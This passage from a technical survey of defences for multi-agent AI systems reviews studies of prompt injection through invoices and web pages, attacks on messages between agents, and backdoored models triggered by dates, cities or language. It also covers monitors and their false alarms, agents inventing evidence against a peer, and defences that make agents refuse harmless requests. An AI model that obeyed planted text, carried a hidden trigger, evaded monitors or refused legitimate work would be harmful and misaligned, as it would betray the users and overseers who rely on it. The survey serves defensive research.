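Test results also depend on how capable the tester's attacker is. When Hofer and colleagues replaced GPT-5 with the weaker GPT-5 mini as the writer of general-purpose attacks, the success rate against GPT-5 fell from 4.7% to 0.4%. Only 29% of the attacks on GPT-5 that their scoring model marked as successful had actually succeeded, so they used AgentDojo's checks for the final results.

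Testing on a substitute model can mislead in the same way. Texts adjusted using Qwen3-4B's internal calculations succeeded in less than 2% of runs against GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. That result is weak evidence of how texts developed directly against those two models would perform.

People can find weaknesses that automated attackers miss, so a public competition is another useful test. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a competition in which 464 participants made about 271,000 attempts. Participants successfully attacked all 13 models, with success rates of 0.5% to 8.5% per attempt. They could see the whole conversation, so they had more information than most outsiders would.

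### Triggers that nobody knows

Repeated testing can't rule out a backdoor whose trigger the tester doesn't know. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 125 trillion three-word phrases. At a million tests per second, trying them all would take about four years, and trying all four-word phrases would take about 200,000 years. A trigger may also be a sequence of web pages, a pattern of movement, agreement among several agents, or a phrase that works only when a certain note is in memory.

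If a tester runs the system 1,000 times independently and sees no harmful behaviour, they can be 95% confident that the rate in similar runs is below about 0.3%. This bound does not apply to the rate in runs that contain a rare trigger, such as an unusual reference code.

Testing is better at finding common triggers than rare ones, so a realistic test should take agents all the way through their normal work, including checkouts, month-end payments and software releases. A tester who completed a purchase and logged the agent's connections could have caught Fogel and colleagues' checkout backdoor.

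A company can inspect some hiding places directly, by comparing a model's chat template with the developer's original and reading the notes in its agents' memories. It can't read a model's weights in the same way. To test its monitoring, it can plant its own backdoors in a test copy and measure how often the monitoring catches the harmful act, although a good result with known triggers doesn't prove that it will catch acts set off by unknown triggers.

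### What a test report must state

Yang and colleagues recommend stating what unit every attack success rate counts, such as runs, messages or agents, and exactly what qualifies as a success. They also recommend recording the model, the settings, the state of the environment and the version of the program that judges the result.

A test report should also state what the attacker could see and change, whether the attacker could revise a failed attempt, and how many attempts each case allowed. It should say whether the test forced the agents to encounter the attack and how long the testers observed them afterwards. It should also include the results of runs without an attack and the share of ordinary tasks completed, because a team of agents that does nothing would resist every attack.

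For example, "the purchasing team resists 97% of attacks" could describe many different tests. With invented figures, a more useful statement would be:

Testers gave the executor an altered invoice directly in 200 runs, with one attempt per run. The attack text had been written for a different model. The executor paid the test account in 6 of these runs (3%, 95% confidence interval 1.4% to 6.4%) and in none of 200 clean runs. It completed 91% of its ordinary payments correctly in the attacked runs and 94% in the clean runs. The testers watched each run for 14 simulated days. They did not test attackers who revise their text, messages from a compromised reader, or unknown triggers.

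## What blocks attacks that arrive through the environment?

Each defence aims to break one link in an attack: reading the planted text, following it, or carrying out the action it asks for.

| Defence | Link it breaks | What has to be true | Cost in useful work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering content | Reading | Hostile text looks different from ordinary text | The filter may discard material the task needs |
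| Marking content | Following | The model respects the marks | Small for some models, large for others |
| Training the model | Following | Real attacks resemble the training examples | The model may also ignore legitimate guidance |
| Separating the plan from data | Carrying out | The user and the planner are trustworthy, and the planner can foresee the steps | Tasks that need improvisation fail |
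| Detecting or removing backdoors | Following a rule hidden in the model | The defender can inspect, retrain or monitor the model | False alarms, and some ability lost in retraining |

Most published tests use attack texts written without knowledge of the defence, so their results are closer to a best case for the defender. Attackers who adapt to a defence often regain some or all of their success, as *AutoDojo* (2026) found for filters and *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) found for a backdoor detector.

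### Marking and filtering what the agent reads

*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested marking and filtering on long tasks that an agent does by typing commands into a terminal, such as debugging a program or setting up a server. Without a defence, attacks succeeded in 19.6% of runs on average across 19 models. To compare defences, the researchers chose five models, 20 attacks and up to ten tasks on which agents were especially vulnerable.

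Two defenses mark content for the model. Hardened instructions put the user's task in brackets, tell the model to obey only what is inside them, and repeat this rule after everything the agent reads. Delimiters surround each piece of outside text with labels showing its source, along with a reminder not to treat the text as a command.

Other defences changed or removed the text. Paraphrasing used the agent's own model to rewrite the text in neutral language, leaving code and numbers unchanged. A guard model checked each text before the agent read it and replaced anything it classified as malicious with a placeholder.

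| Defence | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 58.2% |
| Hardened instructions | 14.3% |
| Delimiters | 25.7% |
| Paraphrasing | 41.9% |
| Guard model (Qwen Guard) | 43.8% |
| Guard model (Llama Guard) | 44.0% |

These rates are approximate because the tests of different defences did not all cover the same tasks. The guard models were general safety classifiers for chatbots, which may explain why they missed so many instructions hidden in files.

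With hardened instructions, GPT-4o mini completed 9 percentage points more of its proper tasks, while Gemma 3 12B completed 17 points fewer.

Marking was much less effective on AgentDojo's tasks. *RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026) reports that attacks on Gemma 4 12B succeeded 39.5% of the time without a defence, 43.9% with marked tool outputs, and 34.1% when the system repeated the user's request after the tool outputs. INFUSE used stronger wording and different models, and either or both could explain the difference, so a company can't assume that marking will work on its own agents.

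The PromptGuard 2 filter cut the rate to 16.1%. But under attack, the agent completed only 42.9% of its proper tasks with the filter, compared with 64.0% without it. Discarding a poisoned tool result probably also discards information the agent needs for the task.

Filters that block equally many attacks can differ greatly in how many tasks they let the agent complete. In *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), two filters each reduced attack success from 17.5% to 7.5%, but the agent completed 40% of its tasks with one and 90% with the other. All these rates are multiples of 2.5%, which suggests the test had only about 40 cases. *AutoDojo* reports a more extreme example on open-ended tasks, where a filter called ProtectAI reduced two models' completion of ordinary tasks from 46.7% and 36.7% to 1.7% each.

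### Training the model to ignore planted instructions

Developers can also train a model to resist injection. The SecAlign methods show the model a task that contains a planted instruction, along with one response that serves the user and one that obeys the planted instruction, and train it to prefer the first. The benefit carried over to INFUSE's long tasks, where attacks succeeded 25.8% of the time against an ordinary Llama model with 8 billion parameters and 11.5% against its SecAlign version. For the 70-billion-parameter models, the rates were 29.6% and 7.8%.

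This kind of training can teach a model to distrust tool outputs altogether. Dhouib and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to change a password without further help. The service sends a verification code that the agent can look up with its tools. The original model finds the code and changes the password, but the trained model stops and asks the user for the code. The training penalized the model for following bad directions in tool outputs but gave it much less practice at following good ones.

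RAISED, their alternative, uses two copies of the same model. One stays frozen. It invents small tasks, many of which require following legitimate guidance from a tool, and solves them. It then writes attack texts and inserts them into the tool outputs. The other copy, the student, learns to respond to the poisoned version as the frozen copy responded to the clean one. Training minimises

$$
\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\sum_i D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q_i \,\|\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid h'_i)\big), \qquad h'_i \in \{h_i, \tilde{h}_i\}.
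$$

*q*ᵢ is the frozen copy's set of probabilities for the next fragment of text after the clean history *h*ᵢ, and *p* is the student's. The student's input is either the same clean history or a version with the attack inserted, written with a tilde. *D* measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are, and is zero when they match. The total is zero only if the attack makes no difference to the student and its ordinary behaviour hasn't changed.

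These are the results for Gemma 4 12B on AgentDojo and on *AgentDyn* (2026), a benchmark of open-ended tasks in which outside content can include instructions the agent should follow:

| Training | AgentDojo: attacks | AgentDojo: ordinary tasks | AgentDyn: attacks | AgentDyn: ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.5% | 84.5% | 53.4% | 61.7% |
| SecAlign++ | 1.1% | 77.3% | 1.0% | 45.6% |
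| RAISED | 1.0% | 83.5% | 1.6% | 60.0% |

RAISED was about as secure as SecAlign++ and reduced useful work much less. Dhouib and colleagues tested it on three open models, and only against fixed attacks. The method requires access to a model's weights, so a company that rents a closed model has to rely on the vendor's training.

### Keeping untrusted data out of the plan

Training makes a model less likely to obey planted text but can't guarantee that it won't. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and other researchers introduced in 2025, keeps such text away from the model that chooses the actions. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which describes one of CaMeL's successors, explains the parts: a planning model, a quarantined model without tools, and an interpreter, which is an ordinary program that runs the plan.

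Suppose an employee asks the purchasing team to pay an ink supplier's latest invoice, and assume for now that a single agent does the whole job.

1. The planning model reads the request and the descriptions of the tools, but not the invoice. It writes a short program: open the invoice, extract the amount and account number, stop if the invoice is marked as paid, and otherwise pay.
2. The interpreter opens the invoice and passes it to the quarantined model, which returns the amount, the account number and whether the invoice is marked as paid.
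3. The interpreter stores each value with a label that records where it came from and who may read it.
4. Before paying, the interpreter checks the labels against the company's rules.

The attacker can still change the values that go into the plan. How much this matters depends on the rules. A sensible rule would require the plan to look up account numbers in the approved supplier list.

| Change to the invoice | Without rules | With the account rule |
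|---|---|---|
| An added order to make a second payment | No effect, because the plan has no such step | No effect |
| A different account number | The attacker gets the money | The supplier gets the money |
| A higher amount | The company overpays | The company overpays |
| A false "paid" mark | The supplier isn't paid | The supplier isn't paid |

The false mark is an example of branch steering, in which an attacker's data decides which of the planner's own branches the program takes. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated it on agents that operate a computer by clicking on the screen. The plan told the agent to dismiss cookie notices, and a fake notice inside an advertisement sent the agent to the attacker's website. Checking the page's code or asking another model stopped only some versions of the attack.

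The account rule also fails if the attacker has already altered the approved list and the system still labels it as trusted. According to *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), CaMeL's interpreter can also label a value as trusted even though an untrusted condition determined it. The planner trusts the tools' descriptions too, so an attacker could shape the plan by planting text in them.

### Three agents instead of one

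An attack can still succeed when each member of the purchasing team is protected separately. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, built a similar team in which every agent ran CaMeL. One agent queried a database of job applicants, an orchestrator summarised the results, and a third agent sent the summary to a colleague. The researchers planted an instruction in the database. The planning models of the first two agents never received it, but the orchestrator's program pasted the summary containing it into a request to the third agent. That agent's planning model trusted the whole request and added a step that emailed the data to an outsider.

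Multi-CaMeL splits each order into a message and a set of labelled variables. The interpreter rejects any message that depends on a tool's output, and the receiving agent's planning model can't read the variables. In the purchasing team, the message might be "pay this supplier the stated amount", with the amount and account number sent as variables.

Peters-Gill and colleagues ran 949 attacks on each of five models, with no rules about data in place. On average, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no separation, 0.2% with a separate CaMeL for each agent, and never with multi-CaMeL. Most of the successful attacks were against GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without separation, so these attacks can't show how much separation would help it.

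### What a fixed plan costs

On a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, running CaMeL in each agent reduced the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, and by 0.85 points for the strongest two. Most failures occurred because the planner had to fix its program before seeing any data. Sometimes an agent couldn't find readings for the requested dates and returned readings for other dates, and the rest of the plan ran unchanged.

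Separation prevents more useful work when tasks are less predictable. On AgentDyn's open-ended tasks, CaMeL stopped every attack, but the agent completed no tasks. Foerster and colleagues preserved more useful work by having the planner write branches for many possible screens, about 40 per plan. They tested 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete without separation. With separation, it completed 57% of them in at least one of five attempts, but only 28% in a single attempt.

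Their version of CaMeL used 1.88 times as many tokens (the fragments of text that models process) as an unprotected agent. They also adapted FIDES, another design from 2025, which plans one action at a time without showing the planner what the tools return. Their version of FIDES used 29.6 times as many tokens as the unprotected agent, because it sent the full history to the planner again at every step.

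Nguyen and colleagues tried a simplified form of CaMeL on INFUSE's long tasks, and it did not measurably change how often attacks succeeded. However, this version screened only the agent's terminal commands, and the model that chose those commands still read the untrusted text. The result therefore shows the limits of that screening more than those of full CaMeL.

A poisoned note saved in the purchasing team's memory in March can still affect a plan in June. *SPA* (2026) proposes a plan-first design for agents that persist from one request to the next.

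### Why a filter misses a backdoor

A backdoor puts the harmful instruction inside the model, and the trigger may be a harmless fact. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) trained agents to delete files or transfer money when, for example, the user was in Reykjavik or wrote in French. In *SilentCall* (2026), an agent leaked credentials whenever the system date was in 2026. A filter for injected instructions won't catch a city or a date, because neither contains an instruction. The filter also can't delete all such facts, because agents need them for ordinary work.

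*Token by Token, Compromised* (2026) tested filters on backdoored models that handle both text and images. Two classifiers built to catch injected instructions detected almost none of the triggers. A scanner for gibberish caught 70% of the triggers that used lookalike characters, but almost none that used ordinary words.

Plan-data separation would help against backdoors whose trigger is on a web page, because the trigger never reaches the planning model. But if the trigger is the date or the user's location, the planning model may well receive it with the request and could then write the harmful step into the plan.

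### Looking for a backdoor in the model

A defender with access to a model can search it for signs of a backdoor. Poisoned models tend to memorise their triggers, so one of Microsoft's scanners lets the model generate text freely and looks for triggers in the output. Matsuoka reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With so few clean models, the actual false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%.

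The scanner did best on backdoors that always produce the same output. A trigger defined by a topic is harder to find this way. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), the trigger was an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to it, and that text would not have activated the backdoor.

Another method examines the weights without running the model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* describes a statistic that identified part of the trigger phrase in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested. The two models were small, and the triggers were specific phrases, so the method might not find a trigger such as a formal writing style.

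### Removing a backdoor without knowing its trigger

Further training on ordinary data may not remove a backdoor. In *Your Agent Can Defend Itself against Backdoor Attacks*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2025) retrained a poisoned database agent on 3,000 ordinary conversations, and the attack still succeeded 93% of the time.

Huang, Puri and colleagues tested a less direct approach, in which the defender trains a second backdoor with a known trigger into the model. The defender then trains the model to behave normally when that trigger appears, hoping that this also removes the original, unknown backdoor.

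Adding the second backdoor alone erased the original in about 56% of 115 experiments. The original remained intact in 15 experiments and partly intact in 10, and in 19 its trigger set off the second backdoor's action instead. The original never remained fully intact when both triggers were of the same type, such as two cities.

The second step stopped most of the attacks that still worked. After the model was trained to continue the user's task when it encountered the known trigger, the original attack succeeded less than 5% of the time in 21 of 22 runs. When the model was instead trained to announce the trigger and decline the harmful action, the attack's success rate was below 5% in 14 of 18 runs. Training the model to continue the task lowered its ordinary performance by about 4 percentage points.

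Attackers can make backdoors harder to remove by planting several at once. In models with two to four backdoors, adding another erased only about 36% of the original ones. But when the defender knew one of the original triggers and trained it away, attack success for the others was also below 5% in 52 of 60 tests.

All these experiments used one model, Qwen3-8B. The researchers could check their success because they had planted the original backdoor. A company that doesn't know the trigger can't tell whether its model is one of the exceptions.

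### Checking the agent against itself

Li and colleagues developed ReAgent, which looks for a backdoor's effects while the agent works. At each step, the agent's own model checks whether the action matches the reasoning written before it. When the task is finished, the model reconstructs the user's request from that reasoning and compares it with the real one. The first check should catch an attack that appears only in the actions. If the attack also appears in the reasoning, the reconstructed request should differ from the real one.

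The results varied across three models and two types of backdoor:

| Task | Attacks that escaped detection | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system | 24–47% | 3–6% |
| Database | 2–33% | 5–10% |
| Online shopping | 10–48% | 12–24% |

At a false-alarm rate of 5%, a purchasing team that paid 1,000 genuine invoices would have to investigate about 50 of them. Comparing the requests after the task is finished is too late to stop a bank transfer, although it may help the company recover the money. The method also relies on the poisoned model to judge itself, which works only if the backdoor has left its reasoning intact.

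Li and colleagues acknowledge that ReAgent has difficulty when the harmful action fits the request. In the shopping task, the backdoor made the agent choose Adidas whenever a user asked for sneakers. The user still got sneakers, so only a comparison with an agent that had no backdoor would clearly reveal the bias.

### When there is no attack to find

These defences are even less able to block harmful behaviour that arises in an ordinary situation. When a company tells an agent to stop customers from cancelling, the request is authorised, the customers' messages are genuine, and the model may have no backdoor, so a filter has nothing to remove. CaMeL's planning model could include guilt-inducing messages in the plan because it is following a trusted request. RAISED aims to keep the original model's behaviour on clean inputs, so it would also keep any tendency to harass customers. ReAgent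 might find that the agent's messages match both its reasoning and the company's request. The company would need to restrict the action itself, for example by limiting how often the agent may contact a customer who has asked to leave.

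## What blocks attacks that arrive in messages, and what works for both pathways?

A digital signature lets an agent check who sent a message and whether anyone has changed it. In the purchasing team, the planner's harness would compute a signature from the exact text of a payment order and a secret key. The executor's harness would check the signature before the model reads the order. If an attacker on the link changes one digit of the account number, the check fails. An outsider's forged order fails too, because the outsider doesn't have the planner's key.

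The signature should also cover a serial number and an expiry date, or an attacker could resend a genuine order. *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* (Ge, 2026) proposes a related safeguard, giving each agent a permission that expires and covers only its current subtask. Signing can't stop an attacker from delaying or deleting messages.

It also does nothing about the altered web page, because the misled reader and planner would both sign in good faith.

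Paul and Nandy report that signing, combined with a record of each message's earlier contributors, cut the success rate of message attacks from 31% to 2.8%. They explain that an attacker can't forge a signature by injecting instructions. But in their strongest message attack, a compromised agent puts the instructions in its own reply, which it could presumably sign like any other. Their explanation doesn't cover this case, so the 2.8% is weak evidence that signing would stop a misled or captured agent.

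### Keeping the source attached

The team can catch the reader's honest mistake only if it tracks where the account number came from as well as who sent the last message. A model may leave the source out of its summary, so the harness has to attach the source itself.

A simple rule gives each output the lowest trust level of anything the agent read while producing it:

$$
\text{trust}(\text{output}) = \min_i \, \text{trust}(\text{input}_i).
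$$

The rule still works after messages are summarised because it ignores their wording, but it soon marks almost everything as untrusted. If the planner reads 20 reports before each order, and each report has an independent 10% chance of containing outside material, about 88% of its orders (1 − 0.9²⁰) will be marked untrusted.

Plan-data separation avoids much of this by labelling individual values. An account number from the approved supplier list can stay trusted even if the price beside it came from the web.

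Labels work only where the software can track information as it moves. Yang and colleagues give the example of Maris, which checks messages and tool calls against a policy but depends on all of them passing through its monitors. A label also records where information came from without confirming that the information is right. If someone has hacked a supplier's genuine website and posted false information there, the label will still correctly name that website as the source.

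### Limiting and watching messages

Three agents have six possible one-way links, and the purchasing team needs only four. The company can remove the two between the reader and the executor, so a captured reader can't write directly to the agent with the bank credentials. The restriction must also cover shared files, or the reader could use one to send the executor a message.

The false report about a supplier's new bank account still gets through, because it goes from the reader to the planner to the executor, as genuine information does. Restricting links between agents removes some routes and gives the planner a chance to object, but it also makes the planner a more valuable target.

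A monitor can look for unusual messages on the remaining links. According to Yang and colleagues, a local monitor may have a detailed history of a few neighbouring agents, while a global one covers more of the system but often has only coarse logs. SAIGuard predicts how a message would change the recipient's state and can block the message before delivery, whereas many other monitors act only after they detect suspicious behaviour.

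Paul and Nandy's monitor compares the team's messages with a map of the expected ones and flags unexpected recipients, unusual volumes and steps in the wrong order. It reduced the success rate of attacks on the orchestrator's coordination from 28% to 4.5%, but that of message attacks in general only from 31% to 24%. A likely reason is that many harmful messages follow the normal route at the normal time.

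If the monitor flags an agent as suspicious, the company can quarantine that agent by suspending its access to tools and holding its undelivered messages. The decision should be based on logs, not on other agents' messages. In Microsoft Research's live tests, agents invented evidence against an accused peer, so an attacker could exploit a quarantine rule that trusts accusations to remove honest agents.

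Paul and Nandy tested their defences separately and together:

| Defence added | Attacks through user input | Attacks through tools | Attacks through messages | Attacks on coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond system prompts | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% |
| Signing and provenance | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% |
| Checking text at each agent's boundary | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% |
| Limiting each agent's tools | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% |
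| Monitoring message patterns | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% |
| All four | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% |

No single defence worked well in every column. Limiting agents' tools stopped every observed attempt to use a tool outside an agent's role, but did not affect message attacks overall, because an agent can also misuse the tools it needs for its job.

These results come from two researchers' tests of one system running on models from 2024. The researchers did not adapt their attack texts to the new defences. The paper gives the overall attack success rate with all four defences as 4.2%, but the rates in its table average 3.2% across the 14 attacks.

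### Warnings and false memories

A company can also try to make its agents more suspicious. *Multi-Agent Security Tax* (Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a simulated chemistry laboratory run by seven agents. After the agents had begun an ordinary project, the researchers sent one of them a message designed to make the team cause an explosion. They never sent it directly to the manager or to the agent that operated the robot, so the attack had to spread from one agent to another.

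Two of the defences were instructions in every agent's system prompt. The passive instruction was to watch for manipulation, and the active one was to warn other agents as well. The other two defences were "vaccines", false memories of having handled a different malicious request safely. In the passive vaccine, the agent remembered refusing the request, and in the active one, it also remembered alerting other agents.

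The researchers measured cooperation separately, by asking agents to do things that were odd but harmless. These are the averages for five OpenAI models:

| Defence | Runs without an explosion | Harmless requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Passive instructions | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Active instructions | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| Passive vaccine | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Active vaccine | 90.0% | 87.6% |

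The instructions made the laboratory safer but its agents much less cooperative. With the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, active instructions prevented every explosion, but agents accepted only 16.7% of harmless requests, down from 91.7%. On average, the vaccines had almost no effect on cooperation.

Each average covers 180 runs, so the active vaccine's small lead over the instructions could be due to chance. The results varied between models. Both kinds of instructions made GPT-3.5 Turbo less safe, and the passive vaccine left GPT-4o mini's rate at 50%.

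Peigné and colleagues tested 12 fairly simple attack messages on models that are now old. They also measured cooperation indirectly, through agents' willingness to accept odd requests, which is only one part of working well together. The warning in *Mind Viruses* stopped that paper's action payloads on newer models, so a short warning may still help, but how much it reduces cooperation needs to be measured again.

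### Choosing the answer that most agents support

Some teams give the same subtask to several agents and combine their answers. *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design* (Wang, Chen and Gong, 2026) presents SecMAS, a rule for doing this when some of the agents are malicious.

SecMAS turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then measures the cosine similarity between every pair of embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. In a group of *m* agents with at most *f* malicious members, each answer's score is the sum of its similarities to the *m* − *f* − 2 nearest answers. The manager agent picks the answer with the highest score.

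With ten agents and at most two malicious ones, the rule compares each answer with the six others nearest to it. Two colluding agents can make their answers match, but each answer still needs to resemble at least five honest ones, because only one of the six can come from the other colluder.

The guarantee assumes that honest answers cluster around the correct one. For any tolerance ε between 0 and 1, each honest answer must have a similarity above 1 − ε to the correct answer with probability greater than 1 − exp(−ε²/2σ²), where a smaller σ means a tighter cluster. Then the chosen answer *y* and the correct answer *y*\* satisfy

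$$
\Pr\big(\cos(y, y^*) > 1 - C^2\varepsilon\big) > 1 - m\,e^{-\varepsilon^2/(2\sigma^2)}, \qquad C = 1 + 2\sqrt{\frac{m-f-2}{m-2f-1}}.
$$

For ten agents and two malicious ones, *C*² is about 10.2. Guaranteeing a similarity above 0.5 with 95% confidence requires each honest answer to have a 99.5% chance of a similarity above 0.95. The guarantee is therefore weak unless the honest agents nearly always give almost the same answer.

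The experimental results are stronger. Wang and colleagues used 500 tasks from five fields. Each of four roles had ten agents, and two of the agents in one role were malicious. Their attack tested false answers on a copy of the system and improved them over 15 rounds. It succeeded up to 100% of the time against ways of combining answers other than SecMAS. When a manager summarised the answers, the attacker made it give a wrong final answer on 61% of news tasks, even without knowing the honest answers, the combining rule or the manager's model. With SecMAS, attacks almost never succeeded, even those designed specifically against it.

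SecMAS suits the purchasing team less well than these results suggest. If ten readers visit the same altered web page, they may agree on a false account number, and SecMAS would choose it. The rule also compares meanings, and two payment orders that differ by one digit have almost the same meaning. A malicious agent could copy the correct order, change a digit and still satisfy the guarantee. The tests did not cover this attack, because the attackers aimed for answers far from the correct ones.

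### Checking the action itself

Every attack in the purchasing example ends with a request to the payment tool, so a check there works whether the false account number came from an invoice, a message or a stored memory. Matsuoka recommends treating each tool call as an untrusted proposal, which a separate program accepts or rejects by fixed rules about the operation and its destination, size and frequency.

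The rule must be specific enough to stop the theft, such as "the executor may pay only accounts on the approved list" rather than "the executor may make payments." Every payment must also go through the check, including those made by automatic retries and background scripts. A rule written in the agent's prompt doesn't count as a check, because the model enforcing it would be the one the attacker has misled.

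Matsuoka cites experiments with AgentWorm, an attack that spreads between agents, in which a sandbox stopped the whole chain of infection. The most specific written warning reduced the attack's success rate only from 65% to 37%. Yet none of the 82 public configurations examined had the sandbox turned on.

Fixed rules can't easily cover every open-ended task, so Ge adds a second language model as a judge, which compares each proposed tool call with the original task. In tests on 1,081 tool calls, five judges caught 93% to 98.5% of the malicious calls that came from injected instructions or poisoned documents. Calls from malicious plugins were harder to catch, and the better-balanced judges caught 75% to 94% of them.

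False alarms are a serious problem for such a judge. Ge calculates that if 1% of tool calls are malicious, only 22.7% of the calls blocked by the best judge running on local hardware would be malicious. Ge assumes an attacker who doesn't know about the judge and can't adapt to it.

For an irreversible act such as a bank transfer, the company can require separate approval. The approver needs evidence from outside the team, because someone who reads only the planner's summary will see the same false account number. A call to the supplier on a phone number already on file could reveal that it is false. If the team pays 1,000 invoices a month, 20 of them involve a new account, and each check takes three minutes, then checking every invoice takes 50 hours and checking only those 20 takes one hour.

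### Memory that the company can trace and revoke

A poisoned note in memory can outlast the agent that wrote it. Matsuoka recommends recording each memory's origin, author and derivation, keeping facts separate from rules, and letting entries from untrusted sources expire. Under this policy, a supplier's catalogue could add a price to the team's memory but not a rule about where to send money. The team would also recheck authority whenever a memory led to an important action.

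*TRACE* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the related problem of what an agent should still believe when it rejoins a team after an absence. The system saves a checkpoint when the agent leaves and compares it with the changes made since. It removes memories that someone has explicitly revoked or replaced. Then a language model looks for later events that might have undermined other memories, and a further check decides whether they did.

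The agent must have permission to use each remaining memory, and the memory must be unexpired, apply to the agent's current task, and have a record of its source. TRACE then selects and signs a limited set of these memories that covers the agent's unfinished duties. If TRACE can't cover those duties, it blocks the return or makes the agent start afresh.

In one benchmark, half the episodes involved memories that were still valid and half involved outdated ones. TRACE kept 92.6% to 98.3% of the valid information and rejected 98.4% to 99.5% of the invalid information, depending on the model. Wiping the memory removed all the valid information along with the invalid, while restoring it in full brought back the outdated information.

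TRACE did less well when later events made a memory wrong without mentioning it. It scored 52% to 89% on a benchmark of such cases, which was still 18.5 to 27.5 percentage points above the best simple method. Its accuracy also fell with longer absences. A system that updated memories as new information arrived scored 80.6% on a subset of the cases, compared with TRACE's 58.9%, but used about four times as many tokens.

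These tests used outdated memories, not ones an attacker had planted. Xiong and colleagues note that recording a memory's source doesn't guarantee that the source was right. The false bank account from the poisoned catalogue could therefore pass all four tests if no later event contradicted it. Once the company discovers the fraud, however, it could mark everything derived from the catalogue as revoked, which would give TRACE a clear basis for withholding the account.

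### Recovering after an attack

The first step in recovery is to take away the agents' ability to do further harm. Matsuoka's plan is to revoke credentials, block outgoing connections, stop agents from forwarding messages or synchronising memories, and make shared storage read-only. The company can do all this before it knows where the attack came from.

Next, the company has to find what the attack left behind. In the purchasing team, the false account number might now be in the supplier list, a monthly summary and a child agent's context. Deleting the original note would leave all three copies in place. Yang and colleagues say that recovery should trace everything derived from the original, revoke any authority it inherited, repair it and then verify that the system is safe again.

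Matsuoka advises rebuilding memories from records with known sources, because an old backup may contain the same poisoned note. Clean agents must not synchronise with infected ones, and the company should restore permissions gradually after testing. Ordinary agents should have no access to the backups, and at least one copy should be offline or under separate administration.

The agents must not be able to edit the logs either. Ge found that OpenClaw kept its logs in an ordinary folder, where a compromised agent could overwrite or delete them.

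### The smallest sets of controls that close every route

A company can't easily tell from a list of defences whether some attack route remains open. Matsuoka's method represents each route as a set of conditions that must all hold for the attack to work. A cut set is a group of conditions chosen so that preventing all of them closes every route. It is minimal if leaving out any one condition would reopen a route.

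Matsuoka applied the method to a hypothetical attack on a large population of agents that carry the same dormant rule. The attacker could put the rule in a widely used model, plant it later in shared memory, or have infected agents pass it to others. Blocking the trigger broadcast would close only the first two routes. Also preventing spread between agents would close all three. A single reliable control on something all three routes require, such as permission to carry out the destructive act, would have the same effect.

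The same method works for the purchasing team. Suppose a theft always needs two conditions:

- *P*: the payment tool accepts an account that isn't on the approved list.
- *U*: the payment becomes final before anyone checks it.

The false account number can reach the payment tool in four ways:

- *I*: the executor copies it from an altered invoice.
- *W* and *L*: the reader copies it from an altered web page, and the planner accepts the reader's report.
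- *K* and *L*: an attacker controls the reader, and the planner accepts its report.
- *M*: someone alters the planner's order on its way to the executor.

With ∧ for "and" and ∨ for "or", the theft happens if

$$
P \wedge U \wedge \big[\, I \vee (W \wedge L) \vee (K \wedge L) \vee M \,\big].
$$

The minimal cut sets are

$$
\{P\}, \quad \{U\}, \quad \{I, L, M\}, \quad \{I, W, K, M\}.
$$

Message signing prevents only *M*, so it leaves three routes open. Having the planner also reject new account numbers from the reader prevents *L*, but the altered invoice still works. A payment tool that accepts only approved accounts closes all four routes by itself, as does holding each payment until someone has independently confirmed the account.

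The answer depends on having listed every route. Suppose an attacker can also add a false account to the approved list. Call this condition *A*. This fifth route needs *A* and *U* but not *P*, because the payment tool will find the account on the list. The minimal cut sets become

$$
\{U\}, \quad \{P, A\}, \quad \{A, I, L, M\}, \quad \{A, I, W, K, M\}.
$$

The payment check is no longer enough unless the company also protects the list. Independent confirmation before the money leaves still closes every route.

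A control must also be reliable to count as a cut. A filter that misses 10% of altered invoices reduces the risk from *I* but doesn't remove it. A second filter built on the same model would probably miss many of the same invoices.

### Comparing the measures

Yang and colleagues describe a defence by five things: the attack path it targets, what it can observe, how and when it intervenes, what it has to trust, and what recovery it allows. Applied to the measures above, their scheme gives this comparison:

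| Measure | Target | Observation | Intervention | Trust | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signing | Forged or altered messages | Message and signature | Rejects a message before the agent reads it | Secret keys, and senders that nobody has misled | None |
| Source labels | Outside text that gains authority | Origin of each value | Blocks a value at a handoff or tool call | Software that labels every transfer | Shows what needs repair |
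| Limited links | Direct influence and spread | Sender and recipient | Refuses delivery | The message router | None |
| Monitoring and quarantine | Unusual behaviour | Some or all messages | Blocks a message or isolates an agent | Complete, honest logs | Stops further spread only |
| SecMAS | A dishonest minority | All answers to a subtask | Chooses one answer | An honest majority that is usually right | None |
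| Permission check | Forbidden acts by any route | Each tool call | Refuses the act | Correct rules and no way round them | None for acts it allowed |
| Separate approval | Irreversible acts | The act and outside evidence | Holds the act | An independent approver | Time to cancel |
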